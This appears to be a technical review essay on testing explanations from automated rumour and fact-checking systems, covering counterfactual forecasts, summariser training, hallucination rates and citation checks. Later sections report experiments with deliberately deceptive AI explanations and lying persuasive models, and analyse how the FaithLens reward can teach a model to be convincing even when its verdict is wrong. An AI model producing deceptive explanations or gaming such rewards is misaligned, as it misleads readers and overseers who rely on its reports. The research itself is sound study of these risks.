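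Their objection applies to counterfactual forecasts too, because these depend only on what the model outputs. An engineer can still use correct forecasts to find out which replies would change a verdict, but would need other evidence to find out how the verifier combines those replies internally, or whether it would behave differently in situations the test didn't include.

### Small shifts in the verifier's confidence

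A change to the input can matter without changing the label. Jingyi Sun, Greta Warren and colleagues account for this in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, where models explain why they are uncertain about a claim. They measure uncertainty as entropy, calculated from the probability *p* that the model gives each label:

*u* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃).

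With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 give an entropy of 1.097, almost the maximum for three labels. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.394.

Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb, record how much the entropy rises or falls, and check whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the word is mentioned. A positive score means the explanations tend to mention the words that had a larger effect on the model's uncertainty.

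Sun and colleagues tested three models on two fact-checking datasets. With ordinary prompting, all six correlations were negative, from −0.03 to −0.13, so the explanations were slightly more likely to mention the words that mattered less. The researchers then identified passages in the claim and evidence that agreed or conflicted, and steered the models' attention towards those passages as the models wrote. This raised the correlations to between 0.02 and 0.10. The improvement is consistent, but even a correlation of 0.10 is very weak, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation.

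Entropy suits explanations of uncertainty but would be a poor choice for explanations of verdicts. If a verifier went from 90 per cent confidence in "true" to 90 per cent confidence in "false", with the rest always split equally between the other two verdicts, its entropy would not change. The earlier test that Sun and colleagues adapted measures the shift in the probabilities themselves. One such measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes. In this example, the probabilities of "true" and "false" each change by 0.85 and the third stays the same, so the distance is 0.85.

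### A test for a rumour verifier

These methods suggest a test for explanations like those of the PHEME rumours:

1. Link each statement in the explanation to the replies that support it.
2. Make several changed versions of the thread. In some, remove or reverse the linked replies. In others, make similar changes to replies that the explanation doesn't rely on.
3. Show the reader the original thread, the verifier's verdict and a changed thread, and require a forecast of the new verdict. Do this with and without the explanation, using separate readers or separate runs of a model.
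4. Run the verifier on the changed threads, including the model that labels each reply's stance, and calculate NSG.

The table shows how this could work for the bridge rumour. According to Explanation A, the gas company has found no leak and users can see a film crew. One verifier relies on the replies about these facts, and the other on the age of the account that started the thread. Both originally predict "false".

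| Change to the thread | Likely forecast from explanation A | Verifier that relies on the replies | Verifier that relies on the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the replies about the gas company and film crew | unverified | unverified | false |
| Reverse them, so that there is a leak and no film crew | true | true | false |
| Remove two complaints about traffic | false | false | false |
| Make the account ten years old | false | false | true |

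Explanation A gets a perfect score on label agreement for both verifiers. In this test, its forecasts are right in all four cases for the first verifier but only one of four for the second. An explanation that mentioned the account's age would do well for the second verifier. The evaluator also has to change things the explanation leaves out, as in the last row, because removing only the cited replies could never reveal what else the verifier depends on.

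Linking statements to replies will often be difficult. A PHEME summary may state only that "most users are sceptical", which rests on many posts. To test this, the evaluator would have to remove enough sceptical replies to change the majority. Removing the posts that the attribution method ranked highest would be easier, but unless the explanation reflects those posts, this would test the ranking rather than the text that people read.

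Removing one reason may also leave the verdict unchanged when another is sufficient. If the film crew's reply is enough for the verifier to answer "false", removing only the gas company's reply won't change that answer, even though both replies contributed. The evaluator should therefore remove the cited replies both separately and together.

Many edits will leave the verdict unchanged. If the verdict stays the same on 80 per cent of the edited threads, a reader who always predicts "no change" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Explanations that led this reader to expect a change after every edit would reduce accuracy to 20 per cent at best. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for threads where the verdict changed and threads where it didn't.

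The opposite problem arises when the verifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to the verdicts. If those for "false", "true" and "unverified" move from 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 to 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31, the verdict changes to "true" because of a shift of only 0.03. Readers can't reasonably predict that. The test would depend less on near-ties if readers instead predicted whether the probability of the original verdict would rise, fall or stay about the same.

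### Unnatural threads and extra work

Editing a conversation is harder than changing a patient's age. If somebody answers the gas company's reply with "no, that's wrong", deleting the company's reply leaves that answer with nothing to refer to, and reversing the reply makes the person who answered appear to support the opposite side. Deleting a post can also cut off a whole branch of the thread. The PHEME verifier relies on the links between posts, so it may then change its verdict because of the thread's unfamiliar shape rather than the reason in the explanation.

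Removing the same number of uncited replies from similar positions would help reveal this problem. The evaluator could also replace a reply with a neutral comment, which keeps the links intact, or remove the reply and all those below it.

A more natural option is to cut off the thread just before the cited reply, which leaves a thread that really existed. But this also removes all later replies, so a changed verdict would be harder to attribute to the cited one. PHEME also allows a natural comparison between different threads about the same story. These threads may differ in dozens of ways, however, whereas Mayne and colleagues could limit most of their pairs to two differences.

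The workload would be manageable with a machine reader. With four changed versions of each of the 1,233 PHEME threads, the verifier would need to make 4,932 new predictions. The reader would make 4,932 forecasts without explanations and, because there are ten kinds of explanation, 49,320 with them. The total of 54,252 forecasts is over four times the number of answers in the original evaluation, and each forecast requires reading two versions of a thread. The test should use the same changed threads for all ten kinds, since edits designed around one explanation may be harder to forecast than edits designed around another.

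People would take much longer. With four changed versions per thread, the doctoral students' sample of 50 threads and 300 explanations would require 1,200 forecasts with explanations and 200 without. Different people should make the two sets of forecasts, because anyone who had read the explanations would remember them. Somebody would also have to check that the rewritten replies meant what the evaluator intended.

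A machine reader brings back the problem that the reader may ignore the explanation, but comparing its forecasts with and without one would reveal this. Another useful control is an explanation from a system that has no access to the verifier, such as PHEME's news-style summary of the whole thread. If the model-centric summaries don't lead to better forecasts than this control, the posts chosen by attribution have added nothing the reader can use.

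### When another system writes the explanation

Most of the encouraging evidence comes from models that explain their own answers. The PHEME summaries, however, come from a separate summariser, whose only information about the verifier's reasons is the selection of posts. The summariser therefore lacks the advantage that Mayne and colleagues attribute to self-knowledge, although their results also show that explanations from other models can be useful.

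*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with a similar division of labour. One model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, Shapley values measured how much each input had contributed, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 described the result in prose. The same two language models then attempted five tasks with and without the prose, including predicting how the forecasting model would respond to changed inputs. The prose didn't improve their accuracy on any of the tasks. When they estimated the size of the forecast's error, their accuracy was 41.7 per cent without the prose and 39.2 per cent with it.

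In that task, however, the readers already had the Shapley values, so the prose mostly repeated them. A person reading about a rumour wouldn't normally have the importance score of every reply, so a summary would add more.

The other paper by Hong and Roth, on questions about Wikipedia passages, includes an experiment closer to the PHEME method. An attribution method found the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer, and the reader used them to predict the model's answer to another question about the passage. Quoting the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

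On PHEME, quoting the most important reply gave the worst scores, and summarising the important replies gave the best. A test of how well readers can predict the verifier's output could reverse that order if summaries leave out details that readers need. The order might also stay the same, because a reply on Twitter, unlike most sentences from Wikipedia, often doesn't make sense alone.

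## What changes when the summariser was trained for another task?

Bilal and colleagues summarised PHEME threads with two versions of BART, one trained on summaries of tweets and the other on summaries of news. Neither was trained to explain verdicts. Each learned from its original task what to keep in a summary and how to phrase it, and this affects how well its summaries score as explanations.

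### What a summariser learns to keep

BART learns from pairs of texts, each consisting of a source *x* and a human-written summary *y*. It predicts the human summary one word at a time, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) + …],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next word of the human summary. The model therefore learns to keep whatever the human writers kept. The loss doesn't depend on whether a reader could judge a claim from the result.

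The news summariser was trained on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. News summaries mostly report what happened, so a model trained on them might well keep the closure of the Marlow Street bridge and drop the argument about whether gas was the reason.

The opinion summariser was trained on a collection that Bilal, Wang and colleagues built from tweets about COVID-19 and British elections (*Template-based Abstractive Microblog Opinion Summarisation*, 2022). They sorted the tweets into 3,100 groups, each with 20 to 50 tweets on the same topic. Three journalists summarised the 2,239 groups that had a clear main story, giving the main story first, then the majority opinion if there was one, then any minority opinions.

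This is closer to what checking a rumour requires, but an opinion about a story is different from a view on whether it is true. In one published example, the story is that the British government has decided to fund a war in Syria, and most users complain that the money should go to hospitals, schools and homeless people. All of them accept the story as true. A model trained on such summaries may report approval or anger as readily as belief or doubt, and a summary that reports only anger gives the reader no verdict.

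A summary of the majority opinion can also leave out the most important evidence. Suppose 15 users say they can smell gas near the bridge, and the gas company replies that its engineers found no leak. The journalists' template had a place for minority opinions like the company's, but the version that Bilal and colleagues describe for PHEME has only the main story and the majority opinion.

*DomainSum* (Yuan and Zhang, 2024) divides the differences between a summariser's training texts and its new texts into genre, style and topic. For the opinion summariser, moving to PHEME changes the topic but not the genre, since both collections consist of tweets. The style changes somewhat, because PHEME's posts reply to one another. For the news summariser, all three change. Both summarisers are also used for a new purpose, justifying a verdict.

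### The experiment that would separate the causes

Because the two summarisers also received different posts, the published scores for informativeness cover only two of the four possible combinations.

| Summariser | Whole thread | Posts that supported the verifier's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on news | 61% | not tested |
| Trained on opinions | not tested | 75–78% |

Filling in the two empty cells would show where the lead of about 16 points comes from. For example, with 77 per cent in the bottom right cell, the news summariser might score 65 per cent with the selected posts and the opinion summariser 74 per cent with the whole thread. Changing the training data would then add 13 points with the whole thread and 12 with the selected posts, while changing the posts would add only 3 or 4. If the two new scores were swapped, the choice of posts would explain most of the lead.

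The two changes might also work only in combination. This could happen if the opinion template needs a clear majority, and selecting posts that favour one verdict creates one. The calculation for this is

interaction = (opinions, selected) − (opinions, whole) − (news, selected) + (news, whole).

If both missing scores were 61 per cent, neither change would have helped on its own, and the interaction would be 77 − 61 − 61 + 61, or 16 points.

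The results ranged only from 75 to 78 per cent across the six selections of posts, which suggests that the choice of posts matters less than the training. But even the largest selection left out every post that counted against the verifier's prediction, so the effect of using the whole thread instead is still untested.

Selecting posts also shortens the input. BART accepts only a limited amount of text, and in the 2022 study Bilal and colleagues traced one missing minority opinion to tweets beyond that limit. The same limit may have cut the later replies in long PHEME threads from the news summariser's input. A third column, with the same number of randomly chosen posts, would separate the benefit of choosing important posts from the benefit of a shorter input. The four missing combinations would require 4,932 more answers from the reader, well under half the number in the original evaluation.

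### A template that suits the scoring rule

The opinion template suits the PHEME prompt, which counts users' belief, denial or doubt as grounds for a label. The two summarisers probably differ greatly in how often they state what most users think. When experts examined summaries of opinionated tweets in 2022, they found a majority opinion in 86 per cent of the journalists' summaries but in 8 per cent of those from the news-trained BART. A phrase such as "most users think" was enough for a summary to count as containing a majority opinion, and Bilal and colleagues note that models usually learn these phrases from the opinion training.

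The news-trained model did much better on facts. A program generated questions from the factual details the journalists had highlighted in the tweets, and the experimenters checked how often each summary contained the answer. The news-trained model's summaries did so 67 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the journalists' own summaries, partly because the model's were longer. The 2022 study called this score "informativeness" too. A summariser's "informativeness" can therefore be high or low depending on whether the score is based on facts or opinions.

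An evaluator could test how much of the PHEME result depends on this match between template and prompt. The reader would judge the same summaries again, this time prompted to use evidence and ignore users' unsupported beliefs. It could still assign a label based on "the gas company found no leak", but no longer on "most users are sceptical". If the opinion summariser's lead shrank sharply, most of it must have come from the scoring rule.

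Bilal and colleagues chose the opinion template because users' opinions are an important indicator of whether a rumour is true. But an indicator that helps a model on average can still be a poor reason to give a reader. Zubiaga and colleagues analysed 330 rumour threads, most of them from the events in PHEME, and found that the median true rumour was resolved in about two hours but the median false one took more than 14. Before a rumour was resolved, users mostly supported it whether it was true or false, and they sounded about as certain of the false ones. Among tweets rated for certainty, the median share that were fully certain was 62 per cent for false rumours and 58 per cent for true ones. A false rumour can thus have the support of a confident majority for most of a day. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on relying on users' combined judgements to decide whether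 a rumour is true.

### What the earlier tests found

Bilal and colleagues did not check the PHEME summaries for hallucination (content that the source doesn't support), redundancy, coherence or fluency, because the papers introducing the summarisers had already tested these qualities. Relying on those tests is a sensible way to save effort if the results were good and would also hold for rumours, but neither is clear.

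The 2022 paper examined 30 summaries from versions of BART trained on the opinion data and found hallucinations in eight. Four misrepresented the tweets and four added something that the tweets didn't contain. One summary correctly reported that the United States had the most coronavirus cases and deaths, then stated that the majority were "pleased" about this. Another 12 summaries were missing information, typically an opinion that the journalists had included.

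With only 30 summaries, the true hallucination rate could plausibly be between about 14 and 44 per cent. Even 14 per cent would be a serious problem for explanations, because some of the errors were invented opinions, and a single wrong verb can change the label.

The extra training had mixed effects on the other qualities. Three experts repeatedly picked the best and worst of three versions of BART, and Bilal and colleagues scored each version by the share of times it was best minus the share it was worst. Fluency rose from −0.76 for the news-trained version to 0.44 for the version with the most opinion training, and the score for preserving the meaning of opinions rose from −0.54 to 0.40. The score for avoiding repetition fell from 0.15 to −0.04. The PHEME summaries are still sometimes awkward. In the Ottawa example, the summary generated from the type of input that worked best overall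 begins with a soldier who "dies from shooting dead".

### Errors on unfamiliar text

A summariser's error rate on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict its error rate on another. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of news articles, American legislative bills and medical papers written by GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, two language models with no special training for the task. Linguists, lawyers and doctors marked the summary sentences that the sources didn't support. Perhaps surprisingly, news summaries had the highest share of unsupported sentences. The models more often added outside information when summarising news, and more often misstated what was in the source when summarising the specialised texts.

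Moving to a new domain can therefore change the errors a summariser makes without increasing them. Ramprasad and colleagues hypothesise that models add more unsupported information to summaries of news because they have seen so much news in training. If they are right, PHEME is risky because its events were front-page news. A summariser could add a fact about the Germanwings crash that no reply mentioned.

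Programs that detect such errors can also fail on unfamiliar text. Scores from one automatic measure, QAFactEval, correlated with the experts' judgements at 0.58 on news, 0.27 on bills and 0.09 on medical papers. The medical figure is uncertain because there were few errors to detect. Still, a measure that works on news can't be assumed to work on tweets. The same caution applies to BART's record as a summariser. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), BART-large had the highest consistency score in one test, but the texts were news, the kind of text it was trained on.

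Newer models write better than BART but still make errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators ranked the human summary above each model's 66 to 90 per cent of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. None of the five datasets contained social media posts, but Liu and colleagues found that models had particular trouble with statements that require reasoning or synthesis. "Most users are sceptical" is such a statement, because it depends on reading and counting many posts.

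### When the old style comes along

In *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) directly tested how summarisers perform when moved between datasets of fact-checking explanations. They used 6,451 claims from PolitiFact and 1,838 from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, each with a full article and a shorter explanation written by fact-checkers. They took four summarisers trained on news, trained them further on one dataset and tested them on both. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the four summarisers.

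| Explanations used for testing | News training only | Further training on the same dataset | Further training on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Full Fact | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Training on one organisation's explanations gave almost no advantage on the other's. Russo and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences in style rather than quality. Length supports part of this account, since PolitiFact's explanations average 114 words and Full Fact's 30. If a summariser trained on Full Fact wrote a perfect 30-word explanation in which every word also appeared in PolitiFact's, its ROUGE-1 would be 2 × 30 / (30 + 114), or 0.42. But they didn't have people rate the explanations, so quality may have fallen as well.

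Their examples show how style carries over. PolitiFact's explanations usually end by rating the claim, and Full Fact's don't. When a summariser trained on PolitiFact explained a Full Fact claim that university applications had fallen by 4 per cent, it ended with "We rate this claim True." That rating was right, but the researchers sometimes found a sentence rating a true statement as false. They blame how often such sentences appear in the PolitiFact training data.

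A test based on the reader's verdict can reward a sentence that the summariser invented. Suppose 100 rumour summaries contain nothing about whether the claim is true, and the summariser adds "most users deny this" to all of them because similar sentences were common in its training. The number of summaries counted as informative rises from 0 to 100. If the verifier predicted "false" for 20 of the rumours, the number counted as "faithful" rises from 0 to 20. This can happen even if nobody in the threads denied anything and the summariser had no access to the verifier's verdict.

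Training on both datasets together largely solved the problem of style. One summariser trained this way scored 0.47 on PolitiFact and 0.37 on Full Fact, about the same as separate versions trained for each. But this requires explanations in the right style, which PHEME lacks. Russo and colleagues found that, without training data, selecting the sentences closest in meaning to the claim usually scored higher than having a news-trained summariser write new text. They selected two sentences for Full Fact and six for PolitiFact. Bilal and colleagues tried only single replies on PHEME, so quoting a few relevant replies together would be a useful comparison. Quoting avoids invented sentences, though quotations can still mislead when taken out of context.

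### Checking each sentence against the thread

An evaluator can check for invented content without a gold explanation, because the source is available. Ramprasad and colleagues' experts did this by marking any sentence with information that the source neither contained nor readily implied. The simplest score is

support rate = (sentences that the posts support) / (all sentences in the explanation).

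Whether a source supports a summary is separate from whether the summary is true. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summarisation errors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage.

Suppose a thread about the bridge has 12 posts, of which three deny the leak, one reports it and eight are comments about traffic. No post mentions the police. A summariser writes: "The Marlow Street bridge has closed. The majority deny that there is a gas leak. Police say the closure is for a film shoot." The first sentence is supported by the thread. The third is not, even though the police later confirm it. The second depends on the meaning of "majority", because three of the four users who take a position deny the leak, but they wrote only a quarter of the posts. The support rate is therefore one-third or two-thirds,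 and the evaluator has to decide in advance how to count a majority. This would matter often on PHEME, where comments are common.

The evaluator should check each sentence twice, once against the posts the summariser received and once against the whole thread. If the selected posts don't support a sentence, the summariser made the error. If the selected posts support it but the whole thread doesn't, the selection was misleading.

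### Hiding the citations

Checking citations can show whether an explanation's statements match the evidence they cite. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) does this with a method called citation masking and recovery. A language model writes an explanation with a numbered citation for each piece of evidence. The evaluator then removes every citation to one piece, shows that piece to an annotator and asks which sentences, if any, should cite it.

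In one example, the claim is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time somebody shares a photograph of a sick boy. One piece of evidence is that Facebook doesn't base donations on shares. If an annotator picks the sentence that originally cited this evidence and one that didn't, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. A low score suggests that the explanation cites the wrong evidence, or describes it too loosely for a careful reader to match the description to the evidence.

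Xing and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generated for 100 PolitiFact claims, with five annotators per claim. The models were given the correct verdict and used evidence chosen either by people or by the model itself. GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.74 with evidence it chose itself and 0.63 with evidence chosen by people. No other model scored above 0.53. The annotators judged only one piece of evidence per claim.

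Language models then did the annotation and checked every citation. With GPT-4 as the annotator, the order reversed, and GPT-4's explanations scored 0.67 with evidence chosen by people and 0.60 with evidence it had chosen itself. Citations were adequate throughout in only 31 per cent of its explanations when people had chosen the evidence, and in only 9 per cent when GPT-4 had. Xing and colleagues conclude that human selection of evidence leads to better explanations.

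Part of that gap comes from the number of citations. People chose an average of 3.2 pieces of evidence per claim and GPT-4 chose 5.1, so GPT-4's explanations had more chances to fail. If each piece independently had a 69 per cent chance of passing, about 31 per cent of explanations with 3.2 pieces would pass completely, but only about 15 per cent of those with 5.1. The percentages also depend heavily on the annotator. For the same GPT-4 explanations with human-chosen evidence, GPT-3.5 rated the citations adequate in 66 per cent, while Mistral, a smaller model, rated them adequate in 19 per cent. GPT-4's scores were closest to people's overall, and all the language models' scores matched people's better than those of programs that compared each sentence with the evidence in isolation did.

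The method doesn't test whether the evidence is true. It could also miss an invented sentence that has no citation, such as "most users deny this", so an evaluator would still need to check whether the evidence supports each sentence.

Using it on PHEME would require some changes. The summaries have no citations, so the system would have to number the replies and use a summariser that can cite them. Many replies also make nearly the same point. If five users report a smell of gas and the explanation cites one of them, an annotator shown another's reply would reasonably pick the same sentence, which would lower the score. Grouping replies that make the same point and hiding citations to the whole group would avoid this. Statements about a majority could also cite these groups, since the size of each group is the evidence for them.

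## Can an explanation score well and still mislead people?

One of the test cases in *REFLEX* is the claim that 24 of every 100 children in American schools speak Spanish. According to the evidence, 10.4 per cent of public school pupils were English learners in 2019, and about six in ten young Hispanics say they use Spanish. These figures can't settle the claim, because the evidence doesn't give the share of pupils who are Hispanic. If six in ten Hispanic pupils speak Spanish and hardly anybody else does, the claim is right when that share is 40 per cent. A model nevertheless labelled the claim "refuted" and generated the explanation that the sources put the number below 24 in 100.

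Any reader would infer "false" from that explanation, so it is informative and agrees with the verifier. It therefore gets full marks on both measures, neither of which uses the true label. These scores don't show whether it would mislead people, but several experiments have tested similar cases.

### What people do with a convincing mistake

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. Other people had written the claims to fool players of a guessing game. ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

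| What people saw | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74 per cent of the time with explanations and 73 per cent with passages, compared with 59 per cent with the claim alone. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than those who saw only the claim, and they accepted its verdict 65 per cent of the time. They often did so because the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic.

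Whether explanations or passages are better therefore depends on how often the verdict is right. If that share is *a*, the two give equal accuracy when

0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) = 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.19 / 0.27, or about 0.70. Below that, people would do better to read the evidence. This is a rough figure from small groups (16 people saw each kind of help), and people might grow more sceptical of a tool that often errs. Still, the PHEME verifier is probably well below the threshold.

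Showing arguments for both sides reduced the harm when ChatGPT was wrong, but also removed much of the benefit when it was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but stated that he was third when arguing for it. Someone who doesn't know his rank has little basis for choosing between the two arguments. Adding the passages to the explanation helped less than one might expect. People took as long as they did with the passages alone, but were right only 43 per cent of the time when ChatGPT was wrong.

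### What the reasons add to the verdict

ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict, so people may have followed the verdict and ignored the reasons. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the verdict from the effect of the reasons. Its 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from an AI system and could then change their rating. About half saw only a label, and the others saw a label with an explanation by GPT-3. Roughly half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

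According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh, which sounds like a detail somebody has checked.

In an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Explanations added another 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects. The comparison seems to be with honest feedback, so part of each difference may come from honest feedback making people's beliefs more accurate. Even so, the explanations clearly mattered as well as the labels.

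Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

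Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the label. Invalid deceptive explanations were less effective for false headlines, leaving belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, but the difference for true headlines was not significant. A valid argument makes its label easier to infer, so tests based on the reader's verdict, such as informativeness and label agreement, will tend to favour the most effective deceptive explanations.

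Models newer than GPT-3 can persuade people of both true and false claims. In a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was told to argue for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. Across several leading models, both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and debunking had no consistent advantage. People also rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative than the ones that debunked it, which is a reason not to rely on people's own ratings of informativeness either.

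However, later corrections reversed the effect, and debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. The model in these conversations was also trying to persuade, so the results show what is possible rather than what an ordinary verifier's mistakes would do.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Professional fact-checkers have more reason than crowd workers to question a verdict, because they have to defend it in public. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents about how they work and what they would need from an automated tool. The fact-checkers wanted explanations that trace the model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. They could use such explanations to repeat the check.

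Suppose that a verifier labels the Marlow Street bridge rumour "false" and a system produces one of these two explanations:

- Most users deny that there is a gas leak.
- The verdict rests mainly on a reply from the gas company at 2.10 p.m. and two photographs of a film crew. The verifier was only 55 per cent confident, and no reply quotes the police.

Both explanations point to "false", so both are informative and agree with the verifier, but only the second shows a fact-checker which posts to examine and who to call.

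An explanation can also become misleading over time. Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier list of criteria for fact-checking explanations, including that they should reflect what people knew when the statement was made. A summary of a rumour written in the first hour can be reasonable then but badly misleading by the evening. A test that requires only a verdict would give it the same score both times. Warren and colleagues point out that model developers wrote this list from their own intuitions, without asking fact-checkers.

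Ten interviews are too few to show how common these needs are, but other evidence also suggests that professionals differ from the public. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople identify false information but didn't help journalists. A reader who stands in for the public may therefore misjudge what journalists would find useful.

### Rewarding explanations that lead to the right answer

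If researchers also use a reader's verdict to train the model that produces the explanations, as Treviso and Martins did, the model can learn to exploit any weakness in the measure.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, a different team from the one behind the ChatGPT experiment, trained a model to judge whether a document supports a claim. The model writes out its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then its verdict. During the last stage of training, a weaker model reads the document, the claim and the explanation, and gives its own verdict. With *m* for the verdict of the model in training, *s* for the weaker model's verdict and *t* for the correct one, the reward is

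reward = (1 if *m* = *t*) + (1 if *s* = *t*) + (1 if the format is correct).

The middle term is the reward for the explanation. The weaker reader is Llama-3.1-8B, which is also the model that FaithLens started from.

FaithLens reached an average macro F1 of 86.4 out of 100 on 12 datasets, slightly above GPT-5.2's 86.1 and at a small fraction of the cost. The table shows the results when Si, Wang and colleagues changed the explanation reward. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the last column is the average.

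| Explanation reward | Verdicts (macro F1) | Explanations (rating out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reader gives the correct label | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| None | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Strong reader (DeepSeek-V3.2) gives the correct label | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Explanation makes the correct label more probable to the weak reader | 83.9 | 88.2 |

The reward improved the explanations more than the verdicts. A strong reader was less useful, probably because it could find the right label even when the explanation was bad, so bad explanations were rewarded too. This is the same problem as a reader skipping the explanation, but here it also affects what the model learns.

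The last row is more surprising, because this reward compares the reader with and without the explanation, as a careful evaluator would. But any increase in the probability of the correct label, however small, earned the full reward, and Si, Wang and colleagues suggest that this made the reward too easy to earn.

Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They found FaithLens more informative in 47 per cent of cases and GPT-4o more informative in 12 per cent, with the rest tied. GPT-4o did slightly better on readability.

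### Does the correct label solve the problem?

Rewarding an explanation when it leads the reader to the correct label is safer than rewarding it when the reader agrees with the verifier. If the verifier reaches a wrong verdict and its explanation persuades the reader to accept that verdict, the FaithLens reward for the explanation is 0, whereas a reward for agreement would be 1.

Rewarding explanations for leading readers to the correct label, rather than to the model's verdict (label agreement), doesn't remove the incentive to be persuasive. Suppose a model is right about 85 of 100 claims and its explanations always convince the reader. It scores 100 under label agreement and 85 under the correct-label reward. If its explanations for the 15 wrong verdicts also include the opposing evidence, and this lets the reader recover the truth in 8 cases, the label-agreement score falls to 92 and the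 correct-label score rises to 93.

The second reward therefore favours candour only if the model can limit it to the 15 cases where its verdict is wrong. If it could identify these, it could usually correct the verdicts instead. If it presents the other side every time, some readers will also reject correct verdicts, and once that happens in more than 8 of the 85 cases, one-sided persuasion earns a higher reward. An accurate model can therefore learn to be convincing in general, including when its verdict is wrong.

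Whether FaithLens did so is unknown, because Si, Wang and colleagues had explanations graded only where the verdict was correct. They did this to ensure that the explanations were correct and usable, but it excludes the cases where a persuasive explanation does harm. A useful test would take claims that the model gets wrong both before and after training with the reward, and check which version's explanations mislead more readers.

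An explanation that only restates the verdict may also earn the reward. The weaker model is instructed to use the explanation, so "the document supports this claim" could well earn the point.

Rumours would add another difficulty. In FaithLens's task, the document always determines the right answer because the label depends only on whether the document supports the claim, but a thread of replies often doesn't determine whether a rumour is true. If most users near the bridge report a smell of gas and the police later confirm a film shoot, an accurate summary of the thread would support the verdict "true" and get no reward. To get the reward, the summariser would have to ignore the replies or invent some that contradict them. Training on correct labels is much riskier when the available evidence can support the wrong verdict.

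### Rating misleadingness separately

*REFLEX* describes a system that adjusts a model's internal activations to make its explanations fit its verdicts. It doesn't use a reader's verdict as a reward. GPT-3.5 rates the explanations for misleadingness and informativeness on separate scales from 1 to 5. Since misleadingness means inconsistency with the true label, the explanation about Spanish-speaking pupils could reasonably score high on both.

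GPT-3.5 gave similar scores to explanations of right and wrong verdicts. *REFLEX* divides the explanations into two groups by the type of adjustment. In one group, explanations of wrong verdicts averaged 1.74 for misleadingness, compared with 1.52 for explanations of correct verdicts. In the other, the averages were 1.91 and 1.89. An explanation that argues for the wrong label should score much closer to 5. Informativeness scores were almost identical for right and wrong verdicts in both groups.

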